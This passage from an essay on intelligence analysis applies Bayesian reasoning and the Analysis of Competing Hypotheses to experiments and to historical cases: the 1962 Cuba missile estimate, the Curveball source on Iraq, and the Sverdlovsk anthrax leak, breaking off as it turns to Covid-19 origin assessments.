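A company's denial counts against a claim only if the company would be less likely to issue it if the claim were true. In an invented matrix about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Heuer gave no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might announce one course and take the other. Heuer did give weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning an attack.

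The same reasoning applies to a denial from the laboratory. Perhaps 95 per cent of laboratories would issue a general denial if the story were false, and 80 per cent would do so if it were true. A general denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/95 and lowers the probability of theft only from 17 to 15 per cent. A detailed denial, like those from Apple and Amazon over the Supermicro chips, may be stronger evidence because a false one carries legal risk. If 60 per cent of laboratories would issue a detailed denial when the story is false and 10 per cent when it is true, the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

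But that assumes the laboratory knows what happened. A laboratory that has not noticed a theft may issue a detailed denial in good faith. If, as a result, 30 per cent of robbed laboratories would issue such a denial, the probability of theft falls only to about 9 per cent. So a reader should ask whether the laboratory has investigated, as well as whether it is honest.

Silence can be assessed the same way. The figures for a general denial imply that 5 per cent of innocent laboratories and 20 per cent of robbed ones would say nothing. Silence is then four times as likely after a theft (a ratio of 4), which raises the probability of theft from 17 to about 45 per cent. But if the laboratory never comments on rumours, its silence is equally likely either way (a ratio of 1) and leaves the probability unchanged. An analyst therefore needs to know how the laboratory has responded to earlier rumours,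 including false ones.

Missing evidence can mislead analysts in the same way. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies reported "no indication" that it would do so in the near term. Heuer objected that if India was hiding its preparations, the analysts should not have expected to see signs of them. He advised anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the claim were true.

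How much a year without any sign of a stolen model lowers the probability of theft depends on the suspected thief. A foreign government could run the model privately, so the lack of signs hardly lowers the probability. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, so it would count for more. If 200 employees have signed the same non-disclosure agreement, their silence should not count as 200 separate pieces of evidence against the story, because the agreement could explain all of it.

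### Experiments on ACH

Heuer called ACH a "proven process", but researchers have rarely tested it. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal analysis in a January 2000 paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) described Folker's result as a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) called it mixed, because the method had helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

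Cheikes and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They published it again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. Their 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. Each judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The possible causes were a crewman ramming powder into the gun too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the causes after each batch. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, and the later ones friction.

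In both groups, the average participant still gave ramming the most points at the end. ACH did not significantly reduce people's attachment to their first view. It also had no significant overall effect on the correlation between how strongly people believed in a cause and how favourably they rated the next evidence for it. Among people with no experience as analysts, this correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it, a large improvement, but one of these groups had only seven people and the other only five. Experienced analysts showed no benefit.

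A later experiment randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to two groups of 25. One group had half a day of training in ACH and was told to use it, while the other could work however it liked. Both groups had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, with the characteristics treated as independent, gives a 46 per cent chance that the man was a Conda, 31 per cent a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda.

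Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but Mandel and colleagues found that the total averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. The average error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random answers. The analysts who did not use ACH did better on both measures, but with so few people either difference could be due to chance. The results are therefore better evidence that ACH brings no large gain in accuracy than that it does harm.

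The ACH group was much better at judging how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Yet the ACH users who judged usefulness best were no more accurate about the man's tribe. The method gave them a poor way to combine the evidence.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined what the same 50 people had written down. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the other 25 people. Those shares mattered a great deal, because without them the evidence slightly favours the Acanda, the rarest tribe. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer.

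Most of the ACH users did not follow the method. Only five ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as their training required, while 19 combined evidence for and against. Combining both is arguably more sensible than the official rule. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it, not as Heuer or his successors described it. Organisations also change the method. A British defence handbook, for example, tells analysts to score how probable the evidence would be under each explanation and add up the scores.

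Karvetski and Mandel used less tidy evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on a background check and two informants graded on the Admiralty scale. Each case had a counterpart with the evidence reversed, so the answers should have mirrored each other. They missed this by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave worthless evidence, such as a report with a 50 per cent chance of being true, about a third of the weight of perfect evidence. The participants were not analysts and had only brief instructions. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy.

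*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that broke Bayes' theorem into steps. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. So although the calculation with likelihood ratios is mathematically correct, using it does not necessarily lead people to choose better inputs.

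Other tests have also cast doubt on ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Two other experiments examined confirmation bias and the layout of the matrix. Among 161 university students and staff, those who saw the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. Heuer's layout, which puts the explanations in columns, did not have this benefit. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, 66 per cent weighed evidence on both sides without any training in ACH, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. Many analysts may therefore not have the bias that ACH is meant to correct, at least when someone has already sorted the evidence for them.

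No one in these experiments had help from an AI model. A model could suggest explanations and fill in a large matrix within seconds, but it would still need a method for combining the scores. Several copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would add little evidence.

### The case for keeping ACH

Defenders of ACH can accept most of these results and still argue that the method has other benefits. Heuer argued that the matrix records how the analyst reached a conclusion, and that colleagues who disagree can use it to find exactly where they differ. He did not promise that the method would produce a correct answer.

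The data partly undermine this. Dhami and colleagues found that only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that matched their own final matrix. An auditor who read the other nine matrices would have been misled about why those analysts reached their conclusions. In the control group, all 16 people whose reasoning could be checked reached a conclusion that matched it. Only one ACH user applied the scoring scale consistently to all the evidence.

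On the other hand, the auditor would at least have noticed the mismatch, which is harder to spot in an ordinary essay. The experiments did not test the relevant comparison, which is whether a second reader finds more mistakes with a matrix than without one. ACH users were also much more likely to check how far their conclusion depended on particular evidence or assumptions (15 of 25 did so, compared with one in the other group).

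Defenders also say that ACH keeps analysts from overlooking an explanation. The experiments hardly test this, because the researchers supplied the explanations. The instructions named all four tribes, and almost everyone in both groups listed them. Someone reading a rumour about stolen weights gets no such list and may never consider that it began with a misunderstood security drill. Writing down alternatives probably helps in such cases, but nobody has shown that the rest of the procedure helps further.

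A third defence is that the tasks were unrealistic, since real analysts rarely have exact percentages and the captured man had taken a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This reply is persuasive about combining evidence, but less so about deception, which the truth serum removed from the problem. Their results count strongly against the common view in intelligence agencies that analysts have nothing to lose by using ACH. It takes time to learn and apply, and the analysts who did not use it were at least as accurate.

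Analysts should keep the parts of ACH that prompt them to look for something they might miss: the list of explanations, the search for diagnostic evidence, the sensitivity check and the future indicators. They should replace the sum of negative scores with probabilities that include a base rate.

### Correcting and averaging estimates

Mandel and colleagues found that simple arithmetic improved analysts' probabilities more than ACH did. They first adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100 per cent. If someone gives four explanations 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and taking 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction reduced the average error from 23 to 15 percentage points. Dividing each figure by the total instead reduced it slightly more, to 13.

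Averaging the corrected figures from all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent less than at the start. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people, so a small office could use the same method. Three colleagues could each write down their probabilities for the four explanations before discussing them, correct the totals and take the average.

Part of this improvement comes simply from removing extreme figures. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, because the correct answers in this task were not extreme. But averaging also brought the analysts closer to the right order of the tribes, which it did not do for the random answers. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If all three colleagues count a repeated news report as independent, each may arrive at 67 per cent when the answer should be 20, and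 their average will then be 67 too.

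## Two intelligence failures: Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2003

Most of the experiments on ACH used invented problems, but the US government has published detailed inquiries into two real cases in which analysts erred in opposite directions. In September 1962, they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the first had probably already arrived. Forty years later, they told policymakers that Iraq had truck-mounted factories for making biological weapons, but it had none.

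### The Cuba estimate

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose sharply in late July 1962. On 29 August a U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles in the west of the island. The Soviets might have been protecting Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion or preparing to hide something more dangerous behind the air defences.

The intelligence agencies gave their assessment on 19 September in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), and none dissented. They believed the buildup was mainly meant to protect Castro. They wrote that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require them to take far greater risks than before. They thought even a Soviet submarine base was more likely.

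Richard Lehman, a senior CIA officer, reviewed the episode two months later in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962). He concluded that a ship carrying the first large pieces of missile equipment had probably docked on 7 or 8 September.

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had suspected as much. In cables from his holiday in France, he argued that the Soviets might be building such costly air defences to hide a later missile deployment. The Board of National Estimates, which Sherman Kent headed, gave a preliminary reply in a cable published as *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962). The board thought other explanations more reasonable, because Cuba was "leaking like sieve". It added that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal traffic would be a strong sign of a secret build-up.

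The board had thus named a sign to watch for, as Heuer would later advise. On 27 September the president's daily intelligence summary reported that Cuba had barred Western journalists from leaving Havana without special permission. This was close to the sign the board had described, but the board did not revise its estimate.

### Why the true reports looked like the false ones

Refugees and agents had been reporting missiles in Cuba for years. Lehman counted 211 such reports in the CIA's files from before 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. Some informants had described Soviet weapons, even intercontinental missiles, before the Soviets had sent Cuba any arms.

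Between May and October 1962, the CIA checked 138 reports about Cuba against aerial photographs. Only three described missile activity that the known anti-aircraft and coastal missiles could not explain, and the photographs contradicted all three.

From August, Cuba did have missiles, and an untrained observer could easily mistake a defensive one for an offensive one. The CIA's inspector general counted 85 reports of suspected missile activity between 23 August and 14 October, according to the agency's *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962). Only eight stood out as possible signs of offensive missiles. When the inspector general could measure the delay, reports took an average of about 19 days from the sighting to release in Washington.

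One of the eight came from a refugee who had counted 20 Soviet trucks towing 20 trailers through Havana after dark on 12 September. He thought the trailers were 65 to 70 feet (about 20 metres) long and the canvas-covered missiles on them slightly longer. He identified the missile from photographs as the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range type. He had seen the convoy himself, but he also passed on a friend's claim that Soviet-bloc personnel had unloaded missiles at the Havana docks while Cuban dockers were kept away. He did not know the friend's source. The CIA sent out a summary on 21 September. The fuller version, *Possible Missile Site in Havana* (1962), followed on 27 September with a warning that the information was "unevaluated".

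On the Admiralty Code, this refugee rated an F because nobody knew his record. His report would probably have rated a 4 (doubtful) because it conflicted with known Soviet behaviour. The estimate assumed that the Soviets would keep behaving that way, so this assumption would have lowered the grade of evidence that could test it.

In another report, a source in Cuba said that Soviet personnel had unloaded rockets more than 20 metres long at the port of Mariel on 19 September. The report came with an appraisal of "possibly true", a 3 on the scale that attachés and other reporting services used, according to the CIA. Headquarters doubted the appraisal and added a comment that the source had more likely seen SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, though an SA-2 is only about 10 metres long. The CIA inspector general found that headquarters had no better evidence than the estimate itself and photographs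 from 29 August, before the missiles arrived. Hundreds of readers may have seen the comment as part of the report.

Some officers dismissed reports from Cuba wholesale, and one cited stories of Africans with bones in their noses as a reason. The inspector general found three reports that mentioned Africans. None came from an eyewitness, and the only jewellery they mentioned was earrings.

In early September the White House forbade the agencies to publish intelligence about offensive weapons in Cuba without permission, because a leak could have caused a political crisis. Analysts still received the raw reports, but they had no publication in which to compare their interpretations. The CIA's inspector general thought that the ban had inhibited analysis and might have delayed it (*Additional Inspector General Conclusions on Cuban Arms Build-up*, 1962).

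### What the photographs settled

CIA analysts doubted the refugee's report but did not ignore it. On 27 September they received a report from a second refugee, who ten days earlier had seen a military convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. He described trailers about 32 feet long, half the length of those in the first report, but the two accounts agreed in other respects, and the analysts tentatively concluded that both men had seen the same convoy. Between 1 and 3 October they requested photographs of the area.

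No U-2 photographed western Cuba between 29 August and 14 October. One U-2 had recently strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China, so officials kept the September flights away from the anti-aircraft sites. Bad weather then delayed those flights. President Kennedy approved a flight over San Cristóbal after a meeting on 9 October, and a U-2 flew it on 14 October. Photo interpreters identified a medium-range missile site the next day, and Kennedy learned of it on 16 October.

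The photographs confirmed that the missiles were in Cuba. They also showed how quickly a negative result could go out of date. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) described two further launch sites that had not existed on 5 September. But the photographs could not show whether the nuclear warheads had arrived. Russian participants confirmed decades later that they had.

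### Testing Kent's defence

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) conceded that the estimate had come down "on the wrong side" but defended his colleagues' reasoning. They had no reliable sign of the missiles by 19 September, so they reasoned from how the Soviets usually behaved. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and presumably knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent argued that no method could have predicted the decision, because it was a bad one. He noted that the Americans reacted as strongly as his team had expected and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had to withdraw the missiles.

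Lehman's chronology supports Kent on the timing. The CIA circulated the first relevant report on 20 September, the day after the agencies approved the estimate. But analysts could infer little about Soviet plans from the lack of evidence. If missiles were on their way, nobody could have photographed them in Cuba yet, and refugee reports took weeks to arrive. According to a cable of 18 September (*Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*), officials also knew that working anti-aircraft missiles might hide later developments.

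Kent's argument from precedent is weaker. Lehman objected that the estimate gave too little weight to the speed of the deliveries and the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. The Soviets had also recently taken more risk than usual in Indonesia, where their crews sailed six submarines on war patrols during its dispute with the Netherlands, an American ally. Kent acknowledged that his team had not pursued the idea that the Soviets might see long-range missiles as a stronger way to deter an invasion.

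In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) found no sign that anyone had tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger over Castro. Smith noted that Khrushchev expected working missiles to prevent an American attack once Washington discovered them, so fear of invasion could explain the missiles as well as the air defences.

ACH did not exist in 1962, but the estimate and the later inquiries contain enough to reconstruct how a matrix might have looked on 19 September. The scores are approximate:

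| Evidence | Defence only | Missile base |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft sites in several parts of the island | +2 | +1 |
| No known Soviet deployment of such missiles abroad | +1 | −2 |
| The Soviets could expect a dangerous American reaction | +1 | −2 |
| Unusually fast deliveries, with many Soviet personnel | −1 | +1 |
| No missile base in photographs of 29 August and 5 September | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of the negative scores | −1 | −5 |

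The matrix gives the same wrong answer as the estimate, but two of its rows depend on the assumption that the Soviets would be cautious. Without those rows, the explanations tie at −1. Heuer's sensitivity check would therefore have identified this assumption as the most important one, though it would not have shown that it was wrong.

Probabilities would have helped more after the refugee reports arrived. If an analyst had put the chance of a missile base at 10 per cent, and had judged the first refugee's detailed account six times as likely with a base as without one, the probability would have risen to 40 per cent. Even a prior of 2 per cent would have risen to about 11 per cent, and at that level the case for a reconnaissance flight was already strong. The long record of false reports justifies a low prior and a modest likelihood ratio, but not ignoring a report whose details differ from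 the earlier ones. Here the most diagnostic detail was the length of the missiles.

Kent denied that the new reports should have reversed the estimate, and these figures support him. He wrote that, at most, they should have softened its language and flagged a new uncertainty. But his board did not make even those changes. On 8 October, Kent signed a memorandum, included in the CIA's document collection *Prelude to Crisis*, predicting that American reconnaissance flights would not provoke the Soviets into steps such as providing medium-range missile bases, and implying that none were under construction. On 13 October he reviewed a selection of recent reports and saw no reason to change his mind. He wrote in 1964 that two or possibly three of the eight reports should have "stopped the clock".

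The methods would therefore have caught the untested assumption, the outdated photographs and the misleading headquarters comment, but they probably would not have revealed Khrushchev's decision before 19 September. McCone's success does not show that he had a better method. He had a good argument about the purpose of the air defences but little more evidence than his colleagues. A director who always expected the worst would also have been right sometimes, and Kent warned that policymakers eventually stop listening to analysts who do this.

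The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate "one of the greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence, but Smith notes that a few intelligence officers do not count it as a failure. Its practical effect is uncertain. Lehman found no evidence that it had discouraged reconnaissance flights, but the inspector general believed that it had influenced how people handled the raw reports.

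### Curveball's path to the United Nations

In 1962 the inspector general complained that the agencies relied too heavily on photographs and gave too little weight to human observers. In the Iraq case, they relied on a human source they had hardly met.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on truck-mounted factories for biological weapons and had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians. The Germans passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where his codename was Curveball. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces what happened to those reports.

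The Germans refused to let American officers question Curveball, saying he disliked Americans. DIA officers saw their job as passing on his reports and did not try to check whether he was truthful. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), only one American official met him before the war, in May 2000, during a medical examination. The official noticed that Curveball seemed hungover and spoke good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

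In October 2002 the agencies produced a national estimate on Iraqi weapons, written in less than three weeks at the request of senators. They stated that Iraq "has mobile facilities" for producing biological agents, and they had high confidence that it possessed biological weapons. The commission found that the judgement about mobile facilities rested largely on Curveball, and criticised the agencies for not making this clear to policymakers.

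Others had already expressed doubts about Curveball. In April 2002 a friendly intelligence service told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Around the time of the estimate, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing his story. CIA operations officers and analysts argued about him that winter, and the analysts kept defending him.

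On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell was to present the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, the official who had met Curveball raised his concerns by email. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Powell gave the speech without hearing about these doubts. The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's leaders, but Director George Tenet and his deputy did not remember being warned.

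### Corroboration that failed

Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile facilities: Curveball, a civil engineer, a person who reported in the summer of 2002, and an Iraqi major who had defected. A listener could reasonably have taken this as strong corroboration.

The major had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his original report. Analysts kept using the report, first in other assessments, then in the October estimate and finally in Powell's speech. The civil engineer had supplied one report, in June 2001, and he contradicted it in October 2003. The American inquiries published few details about the person who reported in 2002.

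It was unclear whether the sources were even independent. The commission learned that a close relative of Curveball had worked for the Iraqi National Congress. The CIA never established whether the group had coached Curveball, although one former analyst thought it unlikely.

As an illustration, suppose an analyst gave the mobile factories a 30 per cent chance of existing before hearing from the sources, and each report was three times more likely if they existed than if they did not. Four independent reports would raise the probability to 97 per cent, while Curveball's reports alone would raise it to 56 per cent. An analyst who counted sources without checking them could therefore become almost certain.

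Analysts also explained away evidence against the claim. Satellite photographs taken before the war showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the trucks had used. Analysts suggested that the wall was a temporary structure built to deceive American satellites. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no mobile factories, which many American officials saw as further evidence that Iraq was hiding them. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme from earlier inspectors until 1995.

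But if finding a factory would have made the claim more probable, finding none had to make it less probable, at least slightly. Trucks are easy to move, so an unsuccessful search of the whole country was weak evidence against the claim. An unsuccessful search of a site that Curveball had specifically described was stronger evidence. Inspectors visited that site in February 2003 and found no sign of the factories. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspections for mobile facilities had found no evidence of banned activity.

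In May 2003 the CIA and DIA said two trailers captured in Iraq were probably mobile biological weapons factories. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the American search for weapons after the invasion, later concluded they almost certainly produced hydrogen, probably for weather balloons. It found no evidence that Iraq had owned or been developing mobile biological weapons factories. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

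### What better methods would have changed

Before the war, Curveball deserved an F for reliability. The Germans may have deserved a B as the channel for his reports, but that grade did not apply to him. His story was technically plausible and fitted Iraq's past conduct, so a 3 was reasonable at first. Analysts treated it more like a 1 or a 2 because they thought other sources had confirmed it.

The next table compares two matrices, both with reconstructed scores. The first is based on how the analysts apparently read the evidence, and the second uses information that someone in the US government already had by the time of Powell's speech.

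| Evidence | Factories, as read | No factories, as read | Factories, corrected | No factories, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball's detailed account | +2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Reports from the three other sources | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Iraq's earlier concealment | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The wall across the trucks' route | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| No factories found by inspectors | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
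| Sum of the negative scores | 0 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

The corrected matrix reverses the ranking, but it makes the evidence look clearer than it was. If the evidence from the wall and the inspections together was half as likely with factories as without them, the probability of factories would fall from 56 per cent, based on Curveball alone, to 39 per cent. Honest analysts would have left the question open and admitted that their estimate depended on a man whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question.

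Both inquiries found that agencies had not followed existing procedures. The DIA had not vetted its source or withdrawn a report it knew was unreliable. The Senate committee found that the agencies were so sure Iraq had illegal weapons that they had not used their established methods for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate. In these respects, the Iraq case shows what happens when analysts neglect the methods more than it shows how well the methods work. Some people never received the warnings about Curveball, so the grading system could not have helped them.

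Checking Curveball properly would probably not have led analysts to conclude that Iraq had no biological weapons. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain about Iraq's weapons but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. Jervis's argument is persuasive about Iraq's weapons in general, but Curveball's claim about mobile factories was specific enough to check, and it had failed some checks before the war.

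### The reforms after 2004

The December 2004 law that required structured techniques also created the post of director of national intelligence. The director had to make someone responsible for checking the objectivity and quality of analysis, and to set up a process for alternative analysis. In 2007 the new office first issued ICD 203, which tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Agency heads also had to submit formal assessments of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources behind a national estimate's main judgements. By then, according to Smith, new CIA analysts were studying past cases, including the Cuban missile crisis, in a four-month training programme.

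These rules address most of the faults in the Curveball case, but little public evidence shows whether they have made intelligence more accurate. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use criteria based on ICD 203 to rate 64 reports on hypothetical problems. Even after training, the raters disagreed too much for one person's score to be reliable. Averages across several raters were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended using at least three. The experiment did not test whether reports that meet the standards are more often right.

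*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that about 94 per cent gave the correct outcome a better than even chance. But the analysts were not American, and many of the forecasts concerned fairly predictable events. American agencies correctly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but underestimated how long Ukraine would hold out. A convincing test of the reforms would compare similar American forecasts from before and after 2007, but apparently nobody has published one.

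## Two disputed laboratory outbreaks: Sverdlovsk and Covid-19

American teams could search Iraq for mobile weapons factories after the invasion, but investigators who suspect a laboratory accident often need the suspect's permission even to visit. Anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and independent scientists could not investigate there until 1992. China still withholds data on the first cases of Covid-19.

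### The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock. People can catch it through the skin, from infected meat or by inhaling spores. In January 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt published an anonymous account of an explosion at a military site in Sverdlovsk, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. American diplomats asked for an explanation that March. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that private sellers had illegally sold meat from sick animals and people had eaten it.

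If the anthrax came from a weapons laboratory, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, and concluded that it had released spores into the air. But people had gone on dying for nearly two months, and the analysts believed inhaled anthrax killed within days, so they supposed the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

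The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical. Most of the human sources were repeating what Soviet doctors had said, and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of attacks with a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated.

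In 1986 Meselson met four Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak, and two years later he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their findings in the United States. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) sets out their explanation. According to the doctors, a processing plant failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, which went on sale as animal feed on 25 March 1979. Animals fell ill from 29 March, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat. Of the 96 people who caught anthrax, 64 died. The doctors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. They said almost no children fell ill because families saved scarce meat for the adults who did the heaviest work, and schools served only inspected meat.

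This fit what Meselson knew about anthrax. The disease was common among livestock in the region, and contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks in Europe and the United States. Twenty-seven people had died in the Soviet city of Yaroslavl in 1927, probably from infected sausage. A leaflet printed in Sverdlovsk on 18 April 1979 warned residents not to buy meat from private sellers. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

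Meselson gave the detail too much weight. The doctors all worked for the government under suspicion and chose which photographs to show, so their accounts amounted to a single source. A leak would also have produced much of their evidence, because drifting spores would infect livestock and give officials good reason to warn people about meat. But Meselson recognised that he needed better evidence and kept asking to visit the city.

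### The map and the wind

In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told a newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, but he was repeating what the KGB had said and gave few details. A few months later, the chairman of Yeltsin's committee on biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

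Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team obtained a list of 68 dead that the government was using to compensate families, checked it against gravestones, and interviewed survivors and relatives. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the autopsies showed the victims had inhaled the spores. That contradicted the Soviet doctors but did not show where the spores had come from.

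Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues traced the source in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Science, 1994). They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and had both home and work addresses for 66 of the 77. They mapped where each patient with known addresses had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these patients, 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it.

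Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so if they caught anthrax there, they caught it during the day that week. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it came from the north-northwest between 4 am and 7 pm. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of weather reports recorded wind from that direction. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km from the laboratory.

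This evidence favoured a leak over contaminated meat. Meat might cause a cluster of cases at one factory or market, but there was no reason for those cases to fall in a strip that matched the wind on a single day and pointed at a military laboratory. A leak would produce that pattern. The evidence was also hard to fake, because the wind readings came from an archive in Colorado and the relatives who said where the victims had worked did not know what pattern their answers would form. The timing also counted against the Soviet account, since the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill.

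A critic had argued that a leak should have caused many more cases close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it travels. By their calculation, the dose along its centre fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4, because the wider cloud reached more people. Experiments on monkeys showed that inhaled spores could take up to about 90 days to cause illness, so the American analysts had not needed contaminated meat to explain the later deaths. Meselson and colleagues could not explain why no patient was younger than 24.

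Meselson now called the evidence "definitive proof", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). It proved that the laboratory had leaked spores, but didn't show what work was being done there. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kg. A very small release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. The evidence for a weapons programme came from Yeltsin and from defectors such as Ken Alibek, one of its former deputy heads. Former programme workers later blamed the leak on maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that the laboratory was responsible.

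Both of the original accounts were partly right. The anonymous report correctly identified the military site as the source, but its figure of a thousand deaths was far too high. The Soviet doctors gave nearly the right number of deaths but the wrong cause. An analyst who accepted or rejected either account as a whole would have been wrong about either the cause or the number of deaths.

### How agencies judged the origin of Covid-19

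In 2021 President Biden gave the American intelligence agencies 90 days to review the origin of Covid-19. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) reports that the agencies agreed the virus was not a biological weapon, and that most judged, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. All considered two explanations plausible: natural exposure to an infected animal, and a laboratory-associated incident. The second included a researcher catching the virus from an animal while collecting samples, so it did not require an escape from a laboratory building.

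They disagreed about which explanation was more likely. ODNI did not name the agencies on each side, but most of their names later became public. The table adds later changes of view and two assessments from outside the United States.

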